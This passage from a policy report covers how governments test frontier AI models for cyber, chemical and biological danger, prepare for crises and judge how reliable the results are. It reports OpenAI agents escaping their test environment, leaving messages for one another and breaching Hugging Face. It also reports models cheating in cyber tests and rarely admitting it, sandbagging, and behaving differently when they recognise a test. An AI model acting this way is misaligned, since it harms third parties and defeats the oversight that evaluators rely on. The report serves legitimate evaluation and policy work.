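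The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show how to perform each step by hand. The models often recommended wrong materials, which beginners would struggle to notice. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

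The trial is good evidence about beginners who had four hours of AI training and used mid-2025 models. It is weaker evidence about the present, because both models and users have improved. Participants also worked in an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so even completing every task did not show that a participant could manage a whole project alone.

Computer-based tests have produced more alarming results. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers on a study in which non-experts with AI beat trained experts on several biology benchmarks and consistently outperformed people who had only internet search. The studies measured different things, and their contrasting results suggest that AI helps beginners much more with answering questions than with laboratory work.

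Scale AI built the chemistry benchmark DualChem with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions, which experts selected and evaluators with doctorates reviewed. Earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests, but DualChem uses realistic questions that could have an innocent or a harmful purpose. The partners signed their agreement in February 2025 and released the benchmark, their first, in October 2026. Scale withheld the questions from developers.

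Scale tested about 30 models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models often disagreed with the experts about how dangerous a question was, and usually answered even when they recognised that it could serve a harmful purpose. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the models showed no tendency to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

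A question set like this can rank models, reveal changes between versions and show which refusals work. A model that can't answer the questions, even after testers try hard to elicit answers, is unlikely to teach a beginner much chemistry. But a good score doesn't measure uplift, because the test doesn't compare the model's help with what people could do using a search engine. A beginner who asked 10 questions of a model with 67% accuracy would get about three wrong answers and might not know which ones. Experts usually write the questions, in terms that a beginner wouldn't know to use. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, warned NIST in 2024 that people easily read success on one task as proof of a wider ability.

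Scoring adds its own errors. *SciHazard* (2026), a paper that introduces a rival benchmark, argues that existing question sets mostly test factual recall and that the models grading the answers lack the expertise to tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous. CAISI's biology safeguard test measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether the details are right. That is reasonable for testing refusals, since a model should refuse before giving any details. It would be a poor way to estimate danger, because a model that invents a detailed procedure would look more dangerous than one that briefly gives a correct procedure.

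Governments can reasonably use cheap question sets to choose where to run expensive laboratory trials. A large rise in scores would justify a trial. Officials may still have to decide before they have a trial's results. Hong and colleagues published theirs about six months after their last session, when newer models were already on sale.

### Forged audio, images and video

Security agencies also face the output of AI systems, such as a forged recording in which a minister seems to order a payment. To test software that detects forgeries, evaluators run it on unlabelled genuine and forged recordings, then count the forgeries it misses and the genuine recordings it wrongly flags. NIST has run public challenges of this kind for years. In its GenAI programme, some teams produce synthetic material and others try to detect it. Britain's Home Office and its partners ran a deepfake detection challenge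 in 2024.

Detectors usually do much worse on forgeries from a generator that was missing from their training data. In a challenge that Facebook organised, which ended in 2020, the best entry scored about 83% on the public test videos. On a hidden set that included unfamiliar material, the winner scored about 65%, where guessing would score about 50%. Detectors and forgeries have both improved since then, but the reason for the drop still applies. A detector learns the traces that particular generators leave, such as a faint pattern in the pixels or an unnatural smoothness in the voice, and a new generator leaves different ones. Messaging apps also compress files, which can wipe out the traces.

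A detector can also learn an incidental feature of the test collection. If every genuine recording came from a studio and every forgery from a laptop, the detector may have learned to recognise studio recordings. Evaluators can check for this by putting genuine and forged speech through the same microphones and apps.

A detector's average score across generators is misleading because the opponent chooses which generator to use. Suppose a detector catches 95% of forgeries from each of four familiar generators and 60% from a fifth, new one. The average is 88%, but an opponent who has tried the detector will use the fifth generator every time, and the agency will catch 60%. Evaluators should therefore withhold some generators from vendors, report the detector's score on each generator separately, and add new generators regularly. They should also let a skilled tester adjust a forgery repeatedly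 until it gets past the detector, as a serious opponent would.

Even a good detector gives an official only a probability that a call is fake. A minister's private office that gets a suspicious call can ring back on a known number. Evaluators should compare detectors with procedures like this, because such checks work even against generators nobody has seen.

### Learning from real misuse

Real cases are the best check on whether evaluators chose the right threat. After an attack, investigators can establish who was behind it, which model they used, which steps it carried out and where a person had to step in. Testers can turn those steps into a new task and run older models on it. If a model that scored badly in the laboratory did well for a criminal, the test was too hard, too short or about the wrong thing. In the gang example, if the criminals turned out to have used AI mostly to negotiate,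 testers would have reason to spend less time on networks.

A report of an attack has to be specific to be useful. The British Prime Minister's statement that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions would not help a tester until investigators could identify the tools and describe what they did. A useful report would also record failed attempts, because these show what the model could not do.

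Reports of misuse are skewed because careful attackers are less likely to appear in them and developers can report only what happens on their own services. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any developer. Evaluators are therefore least likely to hear about misuse of open-weight models, even though these are the models they can access most fully. Developers of closed commercial models see misuse on their services, but they decide how much access evaluators get.

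With a rival state's closed or military systems, evaluators usually have neither. Testing through a rival company's public service would reveal the test questions to that company, and even Kimi K3's ordinary hosting limited the tests AISI and CAISI could run. The nearest substitute is a published model from the same country. A military version may have had extra training on secret data, or may work with tools and sensors that the public model lacks, so the public model's score is closer to a minimum for the military system than an estimate of its ability.

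A more cautious approach is to test defences against the strongest model evaluators can get, with its safeguards off. If Chinese developers are some months behind, a network that withstands an American frontier model without safeguards should also withstand a general-purpose Chinese one. But estimates of the lag are based on published models, and nobody outside a rival's armed forces knows whether it holds for secret ones. The lag is also a poor guide to narrow systems built for one job, such as finding flaws in a single make of industrial controller, which could outperform any general model at that job.

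## Preparing evaluation frameworks before a crisis

Most of the tests described so far took months to build, but a government usually has only days or weeks to respond once a new model or an attack appears. An evaluating body will therefore probably have to get through a crisis with only what it had when the crisis started.

### What has to exist beforehand

Officials need written thresholds that pair a level of measured ability with the decision it triggers. In the hospital gang example, the threshold should specify who will warn the hospitals and how soon, perhaps the health ministry within two days. Officials also need a rule for missing evidence. If nobody had time to test a model in some subject, for example, they might assume it is as capable in that subject as the strongest model tested so far.

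De Mooy describes eight weeks in the summer of 2026 when US officials developed the review process informally, without published criteria or defined timelines. They approved a limited set of organisations for access to new models and did not publish how they chose them. She distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, deadlines and accountability, from official discretion, which depends on relationships and too often on politics. Without a governance process, a company can't tell which findings would delay its release, and nobody can check afterwards whether officials treated companies alike.

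Testers need baselines to interpret a score. AISI could interpret Claude Mythos Preview's score on its simulated company network because it already had scores for earlier models and an estimate of how long people would need. Baselines have to come from the same conditions as the new result. AISI gave its newest models up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per run, but had run GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only up to 10 million. Models kept making progress as their budgets grew, so the older scores are fair comparisons only up to the smaller budget. Evaluators who put off rerunning older models at the larger budget may find that the developer has withdrawn them. Human baselines are also hard to get quickly, because specialists need clearances before they can attack a secret test network.

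Signed access terms should cover how many days evaluators have, whether the developer removes filters, how sessions are logged, what the evaluators may publish, and what happens if the developer changes the model during the evaluation. If lawyers negotiate these terms only after the model is ready, evaluators may wait for months, as ENISA did for Mythos 5.

Someone with the right clearance has to be on call every day, because much of the trouble in the summer of 2026 came at weekends. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts about its agents on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. The agents began to compromise Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. AISI's own agents started misbehaving online on Saturday 25 July, and nobody noticed until the Tuesday. The timing may not be chance, since tests that run for days often run over a weekend, when few people are watching.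 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among its repairs a change that lets a serious signal reach a responder within minutes on any day.

The body also needs a working test range with current software and recently checked isolation. Testers who build one in a hurry are likely to leave a connection open or use real targets by mistake. Investigators also need AI models they can use during an incident. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that leading closed models refused to help Hugging Face reconstruct the attack because their filters couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company instead analyzed more than 17,000 log events with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. A government could install and test such a model beforehand, or arrange for a developer to supply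 a less restricted one. Otherwise its investigators may lose a day finding a model that will help.

One named person, with a deputy, should have authority to stop a test, and another should have authority to act on its findings. On 27 June, OpenAI responders traced suspicious network activity to a cyber evaluation, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. By 5 July, OpenAI had found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. It blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day. If a written rule had required ending the run when any agent left its boundary, tired staff would not have had to make that decision at a weekend. Government needs a named person to act on findings because a finding may go to five offices that each wait for another to act.

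A reporting template takes the fewest resources to prepare and is perhaps the easiest item to neglect. An incident template should record which model was involved, when the activity started, when anyone noticed, which outside systems it touched and who knows about it. An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the messages' significance. People are more likely to report something odd if there is a form for it and someone who must read it. A template for test findings should have a space for what the evaluators did not test, because a decision-maker can easily mistake a lack of findings on chemistry, for example, for evidence of safety.

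### A 30-day plan for one unreleased model

The June executive order allows the government up to 30 days with a covered model. The plan below assumes that the developer offers all 30 days and that each subject team needs three weeks, as in the earlier staffing calculation.

| Days | Work | Result | Likely cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Sign the terms, reserve computing power, test the connection with the developer's current public model | A dated checklist | Nobody has tried the connection since the last evaluation |
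| 1–3 | Connect the model, confirm its version, check containment, run short question sets in every subject | A list of subjects that need full tests | Filters still on, low request limits, missing accounts |
| 4–17 | Run the full tests | Scores and logs | Long runs waiting for computers |
| 18–24 | Repeat surprising results and test any new version | Confirmed or corrected scores | The developer sends a changed model |
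| 25–27 | Write the finding and have someone who ran none of the tests check it | A few pages in the standard form | Argument over what is confidential |
| 28–30 | Decide, tell the developer, and delete or return the model | A signed note with reasons and a review date | Nobody present has the authority |

If the short question sets show that the model is no better than its predecessor at biology and chemistry but solves nine of ten hard hacking tasks, up from five, the cyber team runs the full tests and the chemists and biologists go back to other work. The triage should include a check that the model can't get out of its test environment. In March 2026, AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tasks for measuring this.

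The cyber team has to book its computers early so that it can run attempts in parallel. GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts on AISI's December network took a median of 42.6 hours. At that pace, ten attempts run one after another would take almost 18 days, longer than the whole period for full tests, but running five at a time would take under four days. Evaluators can save more time by stopping early on tasks where the estimate is already precise and using the computing budget on uncertain ones. AISI has released a tool for this called optstop.

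In this example, the threshold is a single takeover of a defended network. If the model reaches it, officials will ask the developer to give defenders the model first and will warn operators of critical infrastructure. The threshold also has to include the number of attempts, because a model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 79% chance in 30. If the team could choose the number of attempts after seeing the first results, it could largely determine whether the model crosses the threshold.

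The retest week is the part of the plan most likely to be cut. The release date is fixed, and the finding and the decision need six days, so if the developer takes three days to switch off a filter, the testers will probably take those days from the retests. That would be a mistake, because the model may still be changing, and evaluators who skip the retests might clear a weaker model than the one released. After a newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the first on both of AISI's ranges, AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change its estimates of what the strongest models can do.

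If a developer offered only one week, the testers could keep the first three days of the plan, spend the other four on the subject with the most alarming triage result, and list the remaining subjects as untested. They would then rely on the rule for missing evidence and continue testing after release. An earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. That would have allowed time for proper retests and perhaps a small trial with people, but not for building a range like AISI's December network, which took five months.

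The government can't refuse a release on day 30, because the order gives it no power to block one. It can help choose the trusted partners and pass on any software flaws the tests uncovered. Under the Federal Register text, the Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with industry by early July to confirm such flaws and co-ordinate repairs. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in fiscal 2027. The Research Service also warned that storing sensitive model details on federal systems could attract attackers, which is why the plan ends with the evaluators deleting or returning the model.

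### Four cases by date

Four recent cases show how long it took to get an assessment, and what the evaluators had in place at the start.

| Case | Starting point | Assessment | In place beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Release, January 2025 | CAISI, 30 September 2025 | Open weights, but no public instruction to evaluate Chinese models until July |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | AISI, about a week later | Access, two ranges, a human time estimate, older models' scores |
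| Attack on Hugging Face | Compromise, 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI and two outside research groups, 26 August 2026 | Monitoring that raised alerts from 27 June |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Release, by September 2026 | None by AISI before release | A working relationship with the developer, but no right to test |

CAISI could have downloaded DeepSeek's models at once, but it was not instructed to evaluate them until the AI Action Plan in July 2025, as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) recounts. CAISI compared DeepSeek with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, so much of the work must have taken less than two months. The other six months of the delay came before that. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. A standing instruction to test any foreign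 model that spreads quickly would have prevented most of the delay.

The same centre was much faster once its tests existed, and published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI a week after the model's release. An early DeepSeek report might not have slowed the downloads, though, because many users wanted a cheap model they could run themselves and might not have cared what the Commerce Department thought of it.

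AISI was ready for Mythos Preview because it had tracked cyber abilities since 2023 and, by late March 2026, had published results for seven models on its two ranges. It mostly had to connect the new model and run it. The assessment came a week after the announcement, but AISI may have received the model earlier and spent longer on the work. It is also hard to find a decision that the assessment changed. Anthropic had already kept the model from general release because of its large gain in ability, and AISI advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep good logs, which it would probably have done anyway. The preparation clearly did allow AISI to give an independent account of the model's ability, including its limits, while people were still arguing about the developer's claims.

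Most of the dates in the Hugging Face case come from OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day, 24 days after the first alert it now counts among the early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

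Private organisations did most of the published investigation. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) named the security company CrowdStrike and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, as its outside reviewers. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the activity in May and the decision on 27 June not to stop the test.

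Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent strange files to Hugging Face's servers from 13 May. Other researchers thought this looked like an attempt to find a way in, though they saw no evidence that it succeeded. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI had disclosed one part of this activity, and that it acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

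A government body with a reporting template and investigators on call could have set its own dates for the inquiry and asked for the May logs, but someone would first have had to tell it about the events. Few reporting rules would have covered them, because at the time they looked like a software agent using a password left online. A rule requiring companies to report any agent that left its test environment would have produced a report by late May, but presumably also many reports of trivial incidents.

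The fourth case shows a limit on what preparation can do. AISI had the staff, the ranges and a long record with Anthropic when the company left it out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had done so. A government spokesperson replied that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage calls it a "worrying precedent", and the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argues that testing should be mandatory. That month, the White House had asked American companies to hold new models back from AISI, so better contract terms might not have helped. AISI's best fallback would have been a plan for testing the released version.

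These cases are not a controlled comparison, since they involve an open model, a restricted model, an accident and a refusal, in different countries. AISI may have been quick in April partly because Anthropic wanted the test. The best evidence that preparation saves time is that CAISI went from eight months with DeepSeek to one week with Kimi K3, but by then it had also gained a clear mandate and a British partner.

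### The Orange Book

The United States has had a standing programme to evaluate commercial technology before. In August 1983 the NSA's National Computer Security Center issued criteria for secure computers that became known as the Orange Book. The center's guide for vendors, *Trusted Product Evaluations*, records that the criteria became a Defense Department standard in December 1985. Products could earn one of seven ratings, from D for minimal protection to A1 for a design that the vendor had verified with formal mathematical methods.

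On paper, the programme had much of what an AI evaluation body wants. The criteria were public, and government staff did the rating. The National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) points out that vendors had a reason to take part, because a good rating could distinguish their product from a competitor's.

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Orange Book's emphasis on strict controls and high assurance made evaluation slow and costly for commercial vendors. Each rating applied to one version of a product, and vendors kept releasing new ones. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 got its rating in July 1995, two months after version 3.51 had gone on sale, so buyers had to choose between the evaluated version and a newer one that the rating did not cover.

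The criteria also became outdated. In 1991 the National Academies found that the Orange Book contained little on networked systems and too little on keeping data accurate, and that many people in the market thought it reflected only the needs of defence. By then companies were connecting their computers to one another, so a product could meet the criteria and still have untested weaknesses where attackers were most likely to look.

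The centre tried to fix the delay by letting trained vendor staff analyse changes to products that already had a rating. This is quicker than a new evaluation, but the people checking the update then work for the company that sells the product. An AI evaluation body would face the same choice with every minor release. It should accept a developer's claim that an update is small only if its own short retest confirms this.

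The 30-day plan avoids the Orange Book's worst problem because the evaluation finishes before the product goes on sale, so the finding is available for the whole life of that version. But the evaluation is shallower. The Orange Book's evaluators studied how a system was built, which can support a claim that it is secure, while a month of tests mostly shows what a model did under the conditions the testers tried.

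### Review dates and drills

AI tests become outdated faster than criteria for computers, partly because models solve them. Anthropic, as quoted in the newsletter kenhuangus, reported that Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of the company's own cyber tests and the outside ones it knew of. A threshold based on a test stops working when every new model gets nearly full marks, because every model crosses it and officials can't use it to tell which one is more dangerous.

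How long a threshold remains useful also depends on how fast models improve. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. At the February rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9), but only about 1.6 times in three months. With annual reviews, officials would therefore end up using a threshold written for much weaker models.

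Some thresholds lose their purpose even though the test still works. Once open models catch up with a closed model, which AISI estimates takes four to seven months, restricting the closed model will probably be pointless but will still burden legitimate customers. Safety assumptions can also become outdated, as AISI's judgement about open internet access did. A threshold that counts captured flags needs a rule about cheating, because newer models sometimes get the flag by breaking the terms of the exercise.

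Every threshold should therefore expire, perhaps after three to six months for cyber ability and later for laboratory work, where the evidence changes more slowly. Officials should also review a threshold early if an open-weight model crosses it, if the best model solves most of the test, or if a real attack contradicts the test results. An expired threshold should stay in force until a new one replaces it, and officials should refer each model above it to the decision-maker individually.

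Developers could fairly object that frequent reviews keep changing the standard they must meet. Officials may also be tempted to raise a threshold just after a favoured company's model has crossed it. The body can address both problems by applying a new threshold only to models it receives afterwards, and by keeping some old tasks in every test so that results stay comparable over time.

Drills reveal problems that paper reviews miss, but only where the organisers think to look. On 7 July 2026 AISI published an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Less than three weeks later, AISI's agents began acting improperly online, using internet access that staff had deliberately given them.

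Ideally, the body would rehearse the whole plan twice a year with a model whose scores it already knows. One team could play the developer and send the wrong version, leave a filter on, or bring the release forward by a week. The organisers would start each drill on a Saturday without warning and record how long the testers took to get a first valid score, whether it matched the known one, and who responded when a finding needed a decision.

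## How far the results can be trusted, and who checks the evaluators

In a drill, the organisers can compare the evaluators' score with one they already know. Nobody knows the right score for a new model, so officials have to judge the result by how the evaluators got it. Most of the common errors make a dangerous model look less capable than it is, but a few make it look more capable.

### Effort and computing budget

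Testers who use the first prompt they think of will usually get too low a score, but those who try 50 prompts and report the best result may get too high a score, because part of that prompt's success is luck on those particular questions. NAAIMES, an international network of government testing institutes, counts the second error among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation in its *Best Practice* (2026). It advises evaluators to split their questions into three sets, with two to five questions to study closely for how the model behaves, 70–80% to improve the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the score they report. With a 100-question test, the reported score depends on only 20 to 30 questions, so it is fairer but less precise. Evaluators with thousands of questions can reserve a larger share.

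Even fine-tuning can miss part of a model's ability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that a model's best way of doing a task may be one that no person would use, so training it on human solutions might not bring out its best performance. A simpler cause of low scores is that the company hosting the model has compressed it or set it up badly. Evaluators can catch this by comparing a few early scores with the developer's published ones.

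Researchers have measured the effect of the computing budget much better. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual budget in March 2026. Until late 2025, a larger budget rarely changed results because models got stuck early. The newer models kept solving more tasks as the budget grew, and about 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens.

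AISI followed this with a wider study, which it summarised in a July briefing, *More compute, more capability*. Some of its figures use the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes four times out of five.

| Measure | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon of the best models on cyber tasks | About 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens | About 14 hours at 50 million |
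| The same for one recent model | About 40 minutes at 2.5 million | About 4 hours at 50 million |
| The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network | No model finished below 30 million | Some models finished |

The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months to about three months, although AISI based that earlier estimate on a longer period.

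*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, with five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. In the cyber tests, the harness gave the model feedback on whether it had succeeded and let it continue if it hadn't. That is fair for hacking, because an intruder can see whether a break-in has worked, but it would be misleading for chemistry advice, because a beginner has nobody to say which of the model's answers is right. More computing didn't help on every benchmark. On a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual computing budget.

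Cost seldom justifies a small token budget in short cyber tasks. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10, so five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in the study would cost about $3,550 per model. But each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the last few points are expensive. Evaluators can set the limit where the attacker they have in mind would stop spending. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A criminal gang would probably choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, while a state could afford to spend far more.

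METR (2026) suggests that a single score is adequate when extra spending hardly changes it. When extra spending does change the score, AISI wants evaluators to report the whole curve of scores against budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, officials should treat the last score as a minimum estimate of the system's ability.

### Leaked questions and shortcuts

A model trained on the test questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Evaluators guard against this with held-out questions, which they never publish or give to developers. A much higher score on public questions than on held-out ones of similar difficulty suggests that the model was trained on the public ones. CAISI used private questions in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is one reason to trust its estimate over the developer's higher one.

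Held-out questions don't stay secret indefinitely, because developers may log them during a test. The evaluator should record who may have seen each question and retire the exposed ones.

Models can also find the answers during the test, for example by searching the internet or getting into the scoring software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, and Claude Mythos Preview, the lowest, in 7.8%. AISI found these attempts with a monitoring model that may miss some, so the true rates could be higher.

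Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and evaluators can't rely on models to report it. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models asked about their own cheating called it wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result. It knows of no successful cheating in its published scores, but it wouldn't know about cheating that left no obvious signs. Reading transcripts also takes time that evaluators may not have when releases come close together.

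Transcripts also reveal errors that make a model look weaker than it is. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faulty tools, either of which would look like a lack of ability in a table of scores.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it works out that it is in a test, and the cues can be small, such as an odd company name or a request for a "flag". The open-source agent that AISI ran on its research platform in April even identified AISI by name.

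Tests can make a model look less or more dangerous than it is. A model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly, in a capability test will look less dangerous. In a test of conduct, a model may behave well because it expects someone to read the log. It may also behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, as Anthropic's newer models did in simulations of the summer's incidents.

Evaluators can search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody yet has a good way to measure this. Evaluators can also run the same task with and without the obvious signs that it is a test and compare the scores. If the scores match, either those signs made little difference or the model noticed something the testers failed to remove. AISI compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging in an exercise it published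 in December 2025. Fine-tuning is another option, but the essay's doubts about it apply here too.

### Three in ten and six in ten

Chance causes errors even in a well-designed test. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to prove that the model became twice as good.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the lower limit is about 7%, the true rate at which it would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is about 65%, the true rate at which it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For six successes in ten, the same method gives about 26% to 88%.

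The two intervals overlap between 26% and 65%. A model with a constant success rate of 45% would get three or fewer successes in about 27% of such tests, and six or more in about 26%, so it could easily have produced either result.

Two results can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly, so comparing them directly is more reliable. Together, the two versions succeeded in nine of 20 attempts on The Last Ones. If they were equally good, one would still lead the other by three or more successes about 37% of the time, so these scores don't prove that the later version is better. It probably is, though, because it also completed AISI's industrial range, which the earlier one never did.

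Evaluators would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so 42 attempts would cost about $3,600. Time is a bigger obstacle, because evaluators have the model for only a few weeks and a single run can take more than a day. But more runs would add little for an official whose threshold is a single takeover, because both versions have already achieved one.

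### Secret questions and outside checks

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from tuning their systems to them, but it also means that outsiders can't point out errors, such as a question with two correct answers or a scoring program that rejects a valid solution.

The evaluating body can publish its methods and withhold only the dangerous or reusable parts. Canada's AI safety institute recommends this approach, which it calls selective disclosure. The institute favours openness about a test's purpose and method but would withhold data on weapons or hacking and details of how testers got past a model's safeguards. The evaluating body can also publish retired questions. Before a test, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the question file, so that a cleared reviewer could later confirm that nobody had changed the questions after seeing the scores.

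Several other checks work even when the questions stay secret, and each has its own blind spots:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same team repeats the runs | Luck | A badly designed test |
| A second team sets up the test again | Faults in the harness or scoring | Bad questions |
| Institutes in two countries test the same model | Effects of one institute's habits | Mistakes that both make |
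| A cleared outsider reads the logs | Conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Anything the logs don't record |
| Researchers read the published methods | Weak design | Errors in the withheld questions |

In 2025, members of the international network tested AI agents together. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. AISI was less interested in the scores than in how the teams had produced them, because evaluators had learned from earlier exercises that small changes in method could greatly change the results.

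The British and American institutes also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024, and Kimi K3 in July 2026. But the partners in a joint report agree on a single text, so readers may not learn where they differed. Joint testing would be a better check if each institute recorded its own scores before seeing the other's.

The secrecy of the American framework may make joint tests harder. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, the United States may lose its most experienced second tester of unreleased American models.

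### What the international network has agreed

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made the United Kingdom its coordinator.

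AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should report each evaluation separately, state how uncertain the results are, and write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them. Members also agreed that evaluators should consider different languages, since safeguards may work less well in some.

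The members left five questions open:

- whether every evaluation should start from an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm
- what evaluators should do first when money and time are short
- how much they should publish
- how flexible a standard report form should be
- how to test a complete AI system as well as the model inside it

By July, France, Canada and Singapore had each published their own answer to one of these questions.

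The guidance the network completed in July covers automated question sets, with useful detail on sampling, scoring and logs. But it leaves out agents, safeguard tests, uplift studies and how to interpret results, which are the subjects where a security agency most needs help. Members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

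Although the network's members agree on methods, the guidance gives none of them a right to inspect another's results. Members also have national interests to protect, and CAISI (2026) said it would continue to advocate for American interests in the network. A legislature or auditor can still use the guidance to ask whether its own institute kept the questions used for tuning separate from those used in the final test.

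### A proposal for outside assessors

Under the June order, the NSA helps develop the classified benchmark and its threshold, and its Director makes the final decision on which models cross that threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch the agency's errors. Liu proposes handing the testing to federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit or university-run institutes that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

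The full plan appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The same agencies would write the classified benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would commission one of the centres to test it on isolated computers. The centre would send its sponsor a classified report rating the model on each standard as above the threshold, not above it, or "undetermined". The NSA Director would still make the final decision. Liu takes the idea from FedRAMP, the American programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and government officials decide whether to accept the risk.

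Liu admits that adding another organisation would take time. The government has a model for 30 days at most, so a week spent on a new contract would use almost a quarter of that. The department could avoid most of this delay by signing a standing contract with each centre and testing the connections in advance.

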